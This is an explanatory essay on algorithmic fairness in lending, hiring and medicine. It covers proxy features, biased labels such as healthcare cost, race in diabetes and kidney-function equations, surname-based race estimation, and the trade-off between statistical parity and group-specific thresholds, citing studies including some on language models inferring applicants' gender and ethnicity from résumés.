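Sometimes a person chooses a proxy on purpose, as when a manager who wants to keep out group S writes a rule against people from the north. Deleting the group field does little to stop this manager. An investigator would have to find evidence of the motive or show that the rule has no good business reason.

More often, perhaps, a learning algorithm finds the proxy because the proxy predicts the label. This can happen without anyone at the lender intending or noticing it. Better features can help, because once they are included, postcode may no longer improve the prediction.

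Better features don't help if the label is biased. An algorithm that predicts the label perfectly will reproduce its bias, and features that make the prediction more accurate may make the decisions worse.

These causes can combine. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, describe a résumé-screening system that Amazon abandoned after discovering that it disadvantaged women. The system was trained on hiring records from a male-dominated workforce and learned to mark down terms and experiences more common among women. These terms were proxies for sex, but they helped the system imitate the records only because the records favoured men.

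### The health-risk algorithm

A well-documented case of a biased label comes from American health care. Health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help with complex illnesses, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used tool. The tool did not use race as an input. It predicted what each patient's care would cost, which its makers used to stand in for how much care the patient would need.

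Obermeyer and colleagues had records from a large academic hospital for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically flagged patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, about 26% more than the white patients' average of 3.8.

Cost was misleading because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. In the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses, but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 a year against $7,540). They also made more emergency visits and fewer outpatient visits, which is consistent with poorer access to routine care.

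Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on the programme with a simulation. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. The Black share of the patients selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Finding the problem required comparing the algorithm's scores with a separate measure of illness. Selection rates alone would have made the algorithm appear to favour Black patients, who made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those selected. An accuracy check would not have revealed the problem either, because the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*.

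The remedy was to change the label. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of chronic conditions. The new label reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the case to study the choice of inputs, which also matters. A record of past appointments, for example, may improve a prediction of cost by measuring how easily a patient can see a doctor rather than how ill they are.

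### How well software infers a missing attribute

The study that Dwork and colleagues cited for redundant encoding began as a class project by two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree. They analysed 4,080 Facebook profiles from the university's network and built a statistical model that predicted whether a man was gay from the number of his friends who said they were gay. Gay men had about seven times as many gay friends as straight men, according to FlowingData. The students could not check all their predictions, as Lafsky (2009) noted in *Computer Program Can "Out" Gay Facebook Users*, so the project provided stronger evidence of the pattern than of the model's accuracy.

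Language models now make this kind of inference from ordinary text. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on résumés for jobs in Singapore. They took 100 résumés without names and made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with one of four ethnic groups and one of two genders. The work history and qualifications stayed the same.

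The models identified ethnicity with F1 scores between 0.925 and 0.997, and gender with scores between 0.911 and 0.980. F1, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of guesses for a group that are right with the share of the group's members that the model identifies.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash inferred ethnicity from a single strong proxy, languages, which raised its score from 0.13 with no added details to about 0.97. It inferred gender from several weaker proxies. Its score for gender stayed at 0.47 with languages, then rose to 0.77 with activities, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. Human volunteers did about as well once they had seen all the details.

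The added details also affected the models' decisions. When the models scored résumés separately, or compared each one with a version that lacked the extra details, those suggesting Chinese or white applicants generally did better than those suggesting Malay or Indian applicants. The best- and worst-treated groups differed by an average of between six and seven percentage points in how often their résumés won the comparison or, when scored separately, tied for the top score.

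Tan and colleagues accept that some of the details are relevant to the job, since an applicant who joined a robotics club may be good at solving problems, but they doubt that this explains the whole pattern. The groups' ranking was similar in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations. In a separate test of four models, they changed only the stated language, which none of the jobs required, and the version associated with Chinese applicants won most often in every model. However, they deliberately used stereotyped details, so their figures measure how models react to strong clues, not how much discrimination occurs in real hiring.

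A tool that helps applicants write can add new clues to their gender. Leininger and colleagues had language models write résumés from 30 real but anonymous German job-matching profiles, using 40 different names for each profile. They then deleted the names and converted gendered job titles to a common form. A simple statistical model based only on word use still predicted the gender of the deleted name correctly for 82.5% of ChatGPT's résumés and 87.7% of Gemini's, compared with 50% by chance.

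For ChatGPT, the guesses relied on about five words on average. It tended to call women *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist. In résumés written under men's names, it was more likely to use the gendered words *Fachmann* or *Fachfrau*. The researchers had merged those two words into one form, but the choice between that form and *Fachkraft* still revealed the applicant's gender, so removing names and gendered endings would not have been enough to hide it.

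In the same test, ChatGPT and Gemini could barely tell German names from Turkish ones, with accuracies of 50% and 52%. Removing names can therefore work well for one attribute and badly for another, even in the same documents. Leininger and colleagues stress that being able to recover gender shows only that a screening system could discriminate without seeing a name, not that an employer does discriminate.

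Some evidence also favours removal. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on Japanese résumés and found that all of them favoured women. It compared ordinary résumés with privacy-filtered ones and concluded that the name was the main source of information about gender. Telling the models to disregard names and gender did not remove the bias, so an employer using such models would do better to delete the names.

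Software can pick up a missing attribute even when it isn't trained to predict anything. Companies often group customers by overall similarity, much as [x+1] sorted its website visitors into market segments. In *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026) withheld age and income from survey and census data, then used a technique that places similar people near each other on a map. One dimension of the result had a correlation of up to 0.85 with the withheld attribute. The correlation never exceeded 0.44 with any of five techniques that are more common, so how much leaks depends heavily on the method.

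Bingham and colleagues also prove how far apart such a dimension places two groups. If its correlation with membership is r and one group makes up a share p of the population, the distance between the group averages, measured in standard deviations, is

|r| / √(p(1 − p)).

If two groups are the same size and group membership has a correlation of 0.8 with some dimension, the groups' averages on that dimension are 1.6 standard deviations apart. A company that segmented its customers along that dimension would largely be splitting them by group.

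### Finding and weakening proxies

To find proxies that an overall correlation would miss, Sharma's test looks for the most revealing part of each feature. The analyst divides the feature's values into regions, such as ten equally large bands of income, and flags the feature if

max over R of P(S | X ∈ R) ≥ c.

Here R is a region, X is the feature and c is a cut-off. The feature fails if S makes up a share of at least c of the people in any region.

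A fixed cut-off would treat small and large groups differently. If c were always 95%, a value would have to be 19 times as common inside a group as outside it when the group made up half the applicants. For a group that was 3% of applicants, it would have to be about 614 times as common. Sharma therefore fixes this ratio, called the Bayes factor B, and works out the cut-off from it. Bayes' rule gives

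P(S | R) / P(T | R) = B · π / (1 − π),

where π is the share of applicants who belong to S. Solving for P(S | R) gives the cut-off:

c = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

For the lender, π is 0.5, so a Bayes factor of 19 gives a cut-off of 0.95 and a factor of 3 gives 0.75.

Sharma compared the test with correlation on artificial data in which the group made up 20% of the population. With B set at 19, the cut-off was 0.826. Sharma designed the three features below to be equally revealing at their most revealing point.

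| Feature | Highest share of the group in any region | Correlation with membership |
|---|---|---|
| Membership rises steadily with the feature | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Members are concentrated in one band | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| A rare value that 1% of people have | 0.85 | 0.18 |

All three features fail the test, but a reviewer relying on correlation would probably have noticed only the one in the top row. The test also shows which values of a feature act as proxies. In American census data, it identified "husband" as a proxy for male and "wife" as a proxy for female, whereas a measure of average association would have shown only that family relationship and sex were connected.

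Once the lender has found a proxy, it can try to weaken the proxy instead of deleting it. For example, length of credit history helps predict repayment but also reveals age. The lender could treat every history above a certain length as if it had that length, so the longest histories would no longer identify the oldest applicants.

Sharma's adjuster generalises this idea. It uses the applicant's other features to correct the proxy, and is trained to reduce the highest share of the group in any region while keeping the correction small. It needs data on group membership only during training. On the artificial data, every feature that had failed the test passed after adjustment.

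In the Californian census data, the lowest levels of schooling were about 3.2 times as common in one small racial category as outside it. One version of the adjuster lowered that ratio to about 1.5 and kept 77% of the accuracy that schooling had added. Adding enough random noise to lower the ratio to 2.6 kept only about a tenth of the added accuracy. These results are promising, but Sharma's employer, the lender Upstart, has a commercial interest in the method, and the tests did not involve real loan decisions.

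The main weakness of testing features one at a time is that it misses combinations. Each of the 25 weak features in the earlier example is only 1.5 times as common in S as in T, so each passes easily even with a cut-off of 3, as would all 101. Together the 25 identify an applicant's group 85% of the time. An auditor can detect the combination by training a second model to predict group membership from the whole file, much as Leininger and colleagues did with their résumés, but the result won't show which of the 25 features to remove.

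Lenders often have only estimates of who belongs to S, and these make a proxy look weaker than it is. In one of Sharma's examples, a region that is really 95% one group appears to be 86%, so the lender would have to lower the cut-off to compensate. The problem is worse for postcodes, because a lender that estimated race partly from addresses can't use those estimates to test whether addresses reveal race.

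### When a correlated feature is legitimate

Defenders of blindness reply that these tests count too much as discrimination. They seem right that a lender who uses income to predict repayment isn't discriminating merely because an analyst could use income to guess who belongs to S. In the lender's earlier case, 400 people in S and 100 in T have low incomes. Comparing income with postcode in that case shows why revealing group membership can't be the whole test.

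| | Postcode: north and south | Income: low and high |
|---|---|---|
| How much more common in S than in T | Living in the north: 9 times | Low income: 4 times |
| Repayment among all applicants | 33% and 57% | 20% and 70% |
| Repayment within S | 30% and 30% | 20% and 70% |
| Repayment within T | 60% and 60% | 20% and 70% |

Both features would fail Sharma's test with a cut-off of 3. But postcode does not predict repayment within each group, so it helps the lender only by indicating who belongs to S. Income predicts repayment as well within each group as it does overall.

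The US Federal Reserve's definition of a proxy, which Sharma discusses, draws the same line: a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only through its association with a group. Whether a feature is a proxy therefore depends on what the lender is predicting. Sharma objects to this, but it seems more like an advantage, since a feature can be relevant to one decision and irrelevant to another. The word "only" is a bigger problem, because a feature can be partly a proxy and partly a legitimate predictor. Postcode, for example, might also indicate the value of a house that secures a loan, in which case it would predict the outcome within each group, but less strongly than it does overall.

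Predicting the label within each group is also not enough if the label is biased. Past medical spending presumably predicts future spending among Black patients and among white patients, so it would pass this test. A hospital that wants to find the sickest patients should still distrust it, because the hospital needs to predict illness, not spending.

A feature may also mean different things in different groups. Sonna and Grastien propose judging people by "aptitude", a quality that matters for the task and doesn't depend on group membership, and asking how it appears in each group's records. If people in S often repay informal loans that no bank records, a short credit history may be a bad sign in T and a neutral one in S. The lender would need to know what each group's records indicate about aptitude, which is much the same knowledge a similarity metric requires.

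Even a feature that passes all of these checks can reflect past discrimination. Suppose employers have kept people in S out of well-paid jobs. Low income still makes a loan harder to repay, so income genuinely predicts repayment. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) describes a stricter standard, counterfactual fairness, under which a decision is fair only if the same person would have received it had their protected attribute been different. The comparison has to include everything else that the attribute would have changed. By this standard, a lender treats an applicant in S unfairly if it refuses them a loan that they would have received as a member of T because they would have had a better job.

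The lender can't settle that disagreement by collecting more data on repayment. People who hold the lender responsible only for its own conduct will let it use income, since it didn't cause the wage gap. Others will object, even though income predicts repayment equally well in both groups, because they think a lender shouldn't add to a disadvantage that other people's discrimination created.

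## Whether ignoring group membership causes harm of its own

A blind rule can do harm when its features act as proxies for group membership. It can also do harm when none of them is a proxy and nobody at the lender is prejudiced, because the same feature may be a good sign in T and a bad sign in S. A rule that treats the feature the same way in both groups will then misclassify people.

### When a feature means different things

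Dwork and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example. In a minority group, S, the most talented students go into science and engineering and the less talented go into finance. In the rest of the population, T, the reverse is true. An employer that knows only the majority's habits looks for talent among people who studied economics, so it hires some of the best people in T and the wrong people in S. It may still hire from both groups at the same rate and so pass a parity check. Dwork and colleagues attribute the errors to ignoring membership in S, since an employer that took account of it could look for engineers in S and economists in T.

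The lender could make the same mistake. Suppose it knows only whether each applicant has borrowed from a bank before. In T, a past bank loan is a sign of steady finances. In S, it is a bad sign, because people there usually borrow within their own community and go to a bank only if community lenders have turned them down.

| | S | T | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past bank loan: applicants | 250 | 250 | 500 |
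| Past bank loan: would repay | 50 (20%) | 225 (90%) | 275 (55%) |
| No past bank loan: applicants | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| No past bank loan: would repay | 100 (40%) | 75 (30%) | 175 (35%) |

A blind lender sees only the last column, so it makes all 450 loans to people who have borrowed from a bank. If it picks among them at random, each group gets about 225 loans, but only about 45 of the borrowers in S repay. A lender that also knew applicants' groups would lend to all 250 past bank borrowers in T and to 200 people in S who had never used a bank. About 80 borrowers in S would then repay, and the total number of loans repaid would rise from about 248 to 305. S would get fewer loans overall, but more reliable applicants in both groups would get one.

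Past bank loans are equally common in both groups, so a search for proxies would not flag this feature. The trouble comes from the averaging in the blind score. For an applicant in S with features x, the score is wrong by

r(x) − r_S(x) = P(T | x) · (r_T(x) − r_S(x)).

Past bank borrowers in S have a 20% chance of repaying but score 55%, an error of 35 percentage points. If S made up only a tenth of past bank borrowers, the error would be 63 points for them and 7 points for those in T. The error is larger for the smaller group because the algorithm fits its formula mainly to the majority.

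### Diabetes risk with and without race

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, measured this kind of error in medical data. Early diagnosis helps people manage diabetes, but screening takes time and money. Earlier research suggested that patients typically benefit from screening if their risk of diabetes is above 1.5%. The researchers used survey data on about 18,000 American adults from 2011 to 2018 to fit one model that used age and body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height) and another that also used race and ethnicity.

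The blind model underestimated risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for white patients. When it estimated a risk of 1%, the actual rate was about 0.5% among white patients and 1.6% among Asian patients. Its estimate for a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5 was 1.15%, too low to recommend screening, although close to 2% of Asian patients with that estimate have diabetes. Using the model would have denied screening to nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit, and recommended it to about 9% of white patients for whom the costs outweighed the benefits. The model that used race did not make these systematic errors.

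This is good evidence that ignoring group membership can make predictions worse for every group, but it doesn't show that the harm to each person is large. Many of the patients the blind model misclassifies are close to the threshold, where screening does little expected good or harm. The model also used very little other information, and race might have mattered less if it had included more about each patient.

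Including race didn't correct for a bad label either. In another test, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a model to predict only whether a doctor had diagnosed diabetes, leaving out cases detected by blood tests alone. Even with race as an input, this model underestimated risk in every group, and most severely for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, probably because they have less access to doctors and so are diagnosed less often.

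### The French trial of anonymous résumés

Human readers can make a similar mistake. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015), in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, evaluated a programme in which the French public employment service removed names from the résumés it sent to employers. The service randomly assigned firms that agreed to take part to receive either anonymous or ordinary résumés. The firms that received anonymous résumés were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates.

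Behaghel and colleagues offer two explanations, one of which closely resembles the talent example. A recruiter who knows that a candidate belongs to a minority may make allowances for a weak point in the résumé. For instance, several months without work may be weaker evidence of low ability if other employers rejected the candidate out of prejudice. When the name is hidden, the recruiter gives the gap its full weight.

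Their other explanation is that employers who already treated minority candidates well were more likely to volunteer, so anonymity mostly took away a preference that had helped those candidates. If so, the result is weak evidence about hostile employers, who could decline to take part, and a compulsory scheme might have had the opposite effect. IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination* concludes that anonymous applications can reduce discrimination only where there is a lot of it, and may just postpone it to a later stage of hiring.

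The trial therefore doesn't contradict the orchestra studies. Jurors at a screened audition hear the playing itself, which needs little interpretation, whereas a recruiter has to infer ability from facts whose meaning depends on the candidate's circumstances.

### Taking race out of the kidney equation

Kidney medicine provides evidence from the other direction. American doctors used race in a standard formula for more than 20 years and then removed it. The formula estimates how fast a patient's kidneys filter blood, in millilitres per minute adjusted for body size. Measuring this rate directly is complicated and expensive, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood.

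Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, recount that a 1999 equation raised the estimate of kidney function by 21% for every Black patient and a later one raised it by 16%. The justification was that Black people have more muscle on average, which Obayemi and colleagues call a misconception. The adjustment mattered because patients in the United States can generally join the transplant waiting list before starting dialysis once their estimate falls to 20. A 16% increase would lift an unadjusted estimate of 18 to about 21, so a Black patient could not yet join the list when a white patient with the same blood test result could.

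In 2021, a task force of kidney specialists and patients recommended a new equation that omits race. Lesley Inker and her co-authors had developed it by refitting the formula instead of just deleting the race adjustment, and they checked both versions against direct measurements. According to Physician's Weekly, the old equation overestimated kidney function by a median of 3.7 units in Black patients and 0.5 in others. The new equation underestimates it in Black patients and overestimates it in everyone else.

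*Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* opposes the change, objecting that the same estimate no longer means the same thing in both groups. It reports that an estimate of 75 corresponded to almost the same measured kidney function in Black and non-Black patients under the old equation, but corresponds to very different levels under the new one. One would expect this error from an equation that ignores race. But the old equation's error was also larger for Black patients than for others, and it overestimated their kidney function.

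A lower estimate of kidney function helps a patient who needs a specialist or a transplant, but it can hurt one who needs a full dose of a drug that the kidneys clear.

The change moved more than five million American adults into a different stage of kidney disease, according to *Updated US Prevalence Estimates for Chronic Kidney Disease Stage and Complications*. The share of Black adults with an estimate below 60, a common sign of disease, rose from 7.1% to 9.9%. Among other adults it fell from 7.5% to 5.9%, and some of them may now get treatment later than they should. The effect may be smaller elsewhere. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* studied 21,617 adults in Amsterdam and found a modest rise in kidney disease among people of African ancestry and almost no change in anyone's estimated risk of heart disease.

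Changing the equation did little for transplants at first. The American transplant network barred race-based estimates in July 2022, and HRSA's *Six-month monitoring report for OPTN race-neutral eGFR calculations requirement now available* found no large change over the next six months. Black candidates added to the waiting list numbered 6,605 before the policy and 6,629 after it.

A second policy, in January 2023, had a clearer effect. It required hospitals to identify Black candidates whom the old equation had delayed and credit them with the waiting time they had lost. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) describes a study of 181,314 candidates, 21,119 of whom were credited with extra waiting time, a median of 1.7 years. Transplants for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, with no significant change for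 other candidates. The study compared rates before and after the policy, so something else could have contributed, but a general increase in transplants would probably have helped other candidates too.

At one Chicago hospital, Obayemi and colleagues identified 274 Black patients who were eligible for a correction, but only 109 received one. Another 104 had no laboratory records old enough to prove when they would have qualified.

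The evidence of harm to Black patients from the new equation is thinner. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* reports a concern that lower estimates could lead doctors to give Black patients too little chemotherapy or exclude them from drug trials. In one simulation with 340 Black patients, removing race changed the recommendation on dose or eligibility for up to 18% of them, depending on the drug. But the simulation deleted the adjustment from the old equation instead of using the new one. Yan, Williams and colleagues (2024) found in *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* that this cruder deletion underestimated GFR for Black patients more than any other version they reviewed. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* applied the new equation to 300 Black patients and found a minimal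 effect on doses of diabetes drugs.

### Better measurements instead of race

Race is a crude input even when it improves accuracy on average. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* notes that clinics had no standard way to assign it and no clear rule for multiracial patients. Someone with one Black and one white parent could get two kidney function estimates 16% apart from the same blood sample, depending on which race the clinic recorded. An adjustment based on one population may also fail in another. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* found that, in English patients with moderate kidney disease, dropping the race adjustment from the older equations did not significantly reduce their accuracy for Black people.

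The most persuasive objection to using race here is that a better blood test largely removes the need for it. Laboratories can measure cystatin C, a protein that the kidneys also filter. Yan and colleagues pooled studies of equations based on cystatin C alone and found an average error of 0.5 units in Black patients and 0.1 in others, neither distinguishable from zero. Inker and colleagues concluded in *New creatinine- and cystatin C-based equations to estimate GFR* (2021) that race-free equations using both creatinine and cystatin C were more accurate than those using either alone, and left a smaller difference between the groups.

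Other branches of medicine are also giving up race-based tools, as KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes. Even for kidneys, American health systems have adopted the new equation unevenly, according to McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026).

The critics of ignoring race seem right about diabetes screening, at least when a doctor knows only a patient's age and BMI. The diabetes label comes partly from blood tests, so it is fairly reliable, and patients and doctors both want an accurate answer. But Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that using race might encourage a belief in inherent differences between racial groups, and that some people might reasonably think this outweighs the medical benefit. The critics of using race seem right about estimating kidney function wherever a hospital can afford the cystatin C test. They are also right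 to distrust race as an input when the labels are biased, because an algorithm may then predict that a group needs less care when it has only received less.

It is harder to say whether ignoring group membership causes harm in lending, because the lender and its applicants want different things. Knowing applicants' groups helped reliable people in S when the lender used it to interpret a past bank loan correctly. But a lender that knew only group membership would give all 450 loans to T. Permission to use the attribute would allow both uses. The lender could avoid the problem by asking applicants for evidence of informal loans and learning directly what it had been trying to infer from their group.

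### Checking for disparities without the attribute

A formula can leave out race even if the records include it. Leaving race out of the records makes errors much harder to find. Researchers could see that the kidney equations were wrong in different directions for different groups only because their data included race. Hospitals also needed records of race to decide whose waiting time to correct. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues recommend checking whether risk scores are accurate in each group even if the formula leaves the attribute out.

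A lender that may not ask for race can't do this directly, so auditors estimate it. The usual American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with census figures on what share of people with a given surname belong to each racial group. It then adjusts that share according to where the person lives. With two groups, the formula is

P(S | surname, area) = P(S | surname) · P(area | S) / [P(S | surname) · P(area | S) + P(T | surname) · P(area | T)].

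Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to S. As before, 90% of S and 10% of T live in the north. If the applicant lives there, the estimated probability that they belong to S is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06), or about 86%. If the applicant lives in the south, it is about 7%. The calculation assumes that, within each group, people's surnames have no connection with where they live.

Estimating race from surname and address works badly when groups share surnames. Many Black and white Americans have the same surnames, so the estimate for them depends heavily on address, and an auditor may count a Black applicant in a mostly white suburb as white. A person's estimated race may also change when they take a spouse's surname.

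To turn these probabilities into selection rates, the auditor can assign each applicant to the likelier group or divide each applicant between the groups. Under the second method, someone with a 90% chance of belonging to S counts as nine-tenths of a person in S and one-tenth of a person in T. The table shows the results of both methods for three lenders, each making 450 loans, using postcode alone to keep the arithmetic simple. The calculations assume that repayment within each group doesn't depend on postcode, and that the lender who refuses everyone in S picks borrowers in T at random.

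| Lender's rule | True selection rates, S and T | Estimate using likelier group | Estimate dividing each applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 30% and 60% | 33% and 57% | 35% and 55% |
| Lends only in the south, at random | 9% and 81% | 0% and 90% | 9% and 81% |
| Refuses everyone in S | 0% and 90% | 9% and 81% | 16% and 74% |

Assigning each person to the more likely group makes the lender that chose by postcode appear to have refused everyone in S, and the lender that refused everyone in S appear to have chosen by postcode. Dividing applicants between the groups gives the right answer for the postcode lender, because that lender treats neighbours from S and T alike. It understates the gap whenever a lender approves people in T more often than their neighbours in S, so it is least accurate when discrimination is most open.

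Adding surnames would reduce these errors but not eliminate them, and an auditor who has only estimates can't tell how large the remaining error is. A sample of applicants who state their own race would help if those who answer resemble those who don't. Estimates may still be good enough to show that a large lender needs investigating, but they are a poor basis for compensating individuals, because the lender would pay some people it hadn't wronged and miss some people it had wronged.

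## Whether equal selection rates require treating groups differently

A lender that knows or can estimate its applicants' groups can measure its selection rates and try to make them equal. Equal rates give each group 225 of the 450 loans, but only 150 people in S would repay, so even a lender that could predict repayment perfectly would have to approve 75 people in S who will default. In T, 300 people would repay, so it would have to refuse 75 of them. Borrowers would then repay 375 of the loans instead of all 450.

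This lender holds the groups to different standards. A person who would repay is certain to get a loan in S but has a 75% chance in T. A person who would default has a 21% chance in S and no chance in T.

Another rule could spread this burden differently but couldn't remove it. Suppose the lender approves a share u of the people who would repay and a share v of those who would default, and keeps both shares the same in S and T. Equal selection rates then require

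0.3u + 0.7v = 0.6u + 0.4v,

which holds only if u = v. The lender would have to approve future defaulters as often as reliable borrowers, as a lottery does. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* gives the general result: when base rates differ, parity and equal error rates hold together only for a rule that is no better than chance. The calculation doesn't depend on what the lender knows, so blind rules can't escape it either.

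A lender might still hope to avoid treating groups differently in a narrower sense, by applying one rule to everybody that doesn't use group membership. Most of the technical work is about the drawbacks of doing this.

### Why the most accurate rule has two thresholds

Real lenders don't know in advance who will repay, so they use scores. Suppose the scores are accurate and spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.5 in S and between 0.4 and 0.8 in T. The averages, 0.3 and 0.6, match the two base rates. With a single threshold of 0.47, the lender gives about 38 of the 450 loans to S and 412 to T, and borrowers repay about 280 of them. The lender can reach parity by lowering the threshold to 0.32 in S and raising it to 0.62 in T, but borrowers then repay only 252 loans.

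The most accurate rule under parity approves a person in S when r_S(x) ≥ t_S and a person in T when r_T(x) ≥ t_T, where r_S(x) and r_T(x) are the true chances of repayment for people with features x in each group, and t_S and t_T are constants. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) showed this in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, adapting earlier work by Sam Corbett-Davies and co-authors. The result also holds for a lender with a fixed number of loans.

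The theorem assumes that the lender knows those true chances and may use group membership. It measures success by accuracy, or by any utility in which each approved applicant contributes their score minus a constant c. It also assumes that scores cover the range from 0 to 1 without bunching at any value, mainly to rule out ties. This last assumption fails under perfect foresight, because all 300 reliable people in T have a score of 1 and the lender has to pick 225 of them by something other than score.

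The proof starts by writing the rule's utility as

u(d) = E[d · (r − c)],

where d is 1 for an approved applicant and 0 for a refused one, and r is the applicant's score. Once the selection rates are fixed, so is the number of approvals, and the lender can improve only by approving people with higher scores. Suppose it has approved someone in S who scores 0.35 and refused someone in S who scores 0.40. Swapping them leaves S's selection rate unchanged and raises expected repayments by 0.05. The lender can keep swapping until nobody it refuses in S outranks anybody it approves there, which is what a threshold achieves. The same argument applies within T.

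Each group's threshold is therefore the score that cuts off its approved share. Under parity that share is 45% for both groups, so the thresholds are equal only if the same score cuts off the top 45% of each. This is always the case when the two score distributions match. In the example, the thresholds are 0.32 and 0.62.

Approximate parity also leads to a different threshold for each group. If the lender wanted only to meet the four-fifths rule, with 200 loans to S and 250 to T, its best thresholds would be 0.34 for S and 0.60 for T. Borrowers would repay 259 loans, only seven more than under exact parity. Lipton and his co-authors also show that thresholds remain the best method if the lender promises not to refuse anyone in S whom it would have approved before.

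The theorem doesn't guarantee these gains to a lender with poor data. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that unrepresentative records can make the true chances hard to estimate, and a lender that has seen few borrowers from S may get t_S badly wrong.

### Hiding the attribute from the finished rule

A lender may want equal selection rates but be unwilling, or legally unable, to set different thresholds for different groups. A disparate learning process tries to satisfy both constraints by using the protected attribute in training to equalise selection rates, then producing a decision rule that does not take that attribute as an input. One early version discarded unsuitable rules from an expert system. Others change the training data, or penalise the algorithm when its predictions correlate with group membership.

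Lipton and colleagues make three objections. When the other features fully reveal group membership, the rule is blind only in form, because a powerful enough algorithm can still apply two thresholds. When the features partly reveal it, the rule favours people who resemble members of S, which changes the ranking within each group and can hurt people in S who don't fit the pattern. At any given pair of selection rates, the blind rule is never more accurate than the best pair of thresholds, and it matches their accuracy only if it makes the same decisions.

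They add that the method encourages bad practice, because a lender could improve its results by collecting facts that predict group membership but are unrelated to repayment.

Their simulation of hiring shows how the ranking changes. They generated 2,000 candidates, about half of them women. Past hiring depended only on experience, which averaged 5 years for women and 11 for men. Under the simulation's formula, a candidate with 12 years of experience had a 99% chance of being hired. Women also had longer hair, which played no part in hiring. Lipton and colleagues then applied a disparate learning process designed by Muhammad Bilal Zafar and co-authors.

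The method nearly equalised the hiring rates by giving weight to hair length, with women hired at 105% of the men's rate. As a result, several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience lost jobs they would have got under the old practice, and several long-haired men with too little experience gained jobs. An employer using two thresholds would have hired the most experienced women and the most experienced men.

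Employers have no good reason to record hair length, so Lipton and colleagues also used real data on about 9,000 applicants to a computer science master's programme at a large American university. The data covered 11 years and included faculty judgments on whether each applicant was good enough. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers added bias by changing 25% of the women's positive labels to negative ones. They trained their models on half of the applicants and tested them on the other half.

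The features were only weakly related to gender. A model trained to predict gender from them would rank a random woman as more likely to be female than a random man only 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The blind method still relied on this weak relationship. It changed 43 applicants from admitted to rejected, including five women whose other features were more typical of the men.

| Rule | Women's selection rate as a share of men's |
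|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 71.4% |
| Blind method, at the strongest setting it could reach | 77.6% |
| Two thresholds, at the same accuracy as the blind method | 78.3% |

The difference between 77.6% and 78.3% is too small to matter much. More importantly, the blind method could not raise the ratio any further, whereas two thresholds could bring it to about 100% with less than a 1% loss of accuracy. The harm to women was also limited, since 38 of the 43 people who lost their places were men. But the five women can reasonably complain that a measure meant to correct discrimination against women took away their places because they resembled men.

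*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) describes which women the method would penalise. One of its clues was an applicant's field of interest. It favoured fields that already attracted many women, such as human-computer interaction, and marked down male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. It would therefore penalise women applying to study machine learning, where women were most lacking, and give future applicants a reason to avoid the field.

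Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison on five public datasets, two of which gave very different results. One concerned whether each of 32,561 people earned more than $50,000, with sex as the protected attribute. The other concerned whether each of 45,211 customers would sign up in a bank's marketing campaign, with marital status as the protected attribute. The percentages are again ratios of selection rates.

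| Dataset | Accuracy of all three rules | No constraint | Blind method | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.85 | 31% | 29% | 52.9% |
| Marketing | 0.89 | 82% | 102% | 100.3% |

On the income data, the blind method made the disparity slightly worse, while using two thresholds reduced it considerably. On the marketing data, the blind method reached parity with no visible loss of accuracy, so the advantage of thresholds can be negligible. On the credit card default data, the blind method lowered accuracy from 0.82 to 0.74 and the ratio from 88% to 85%.

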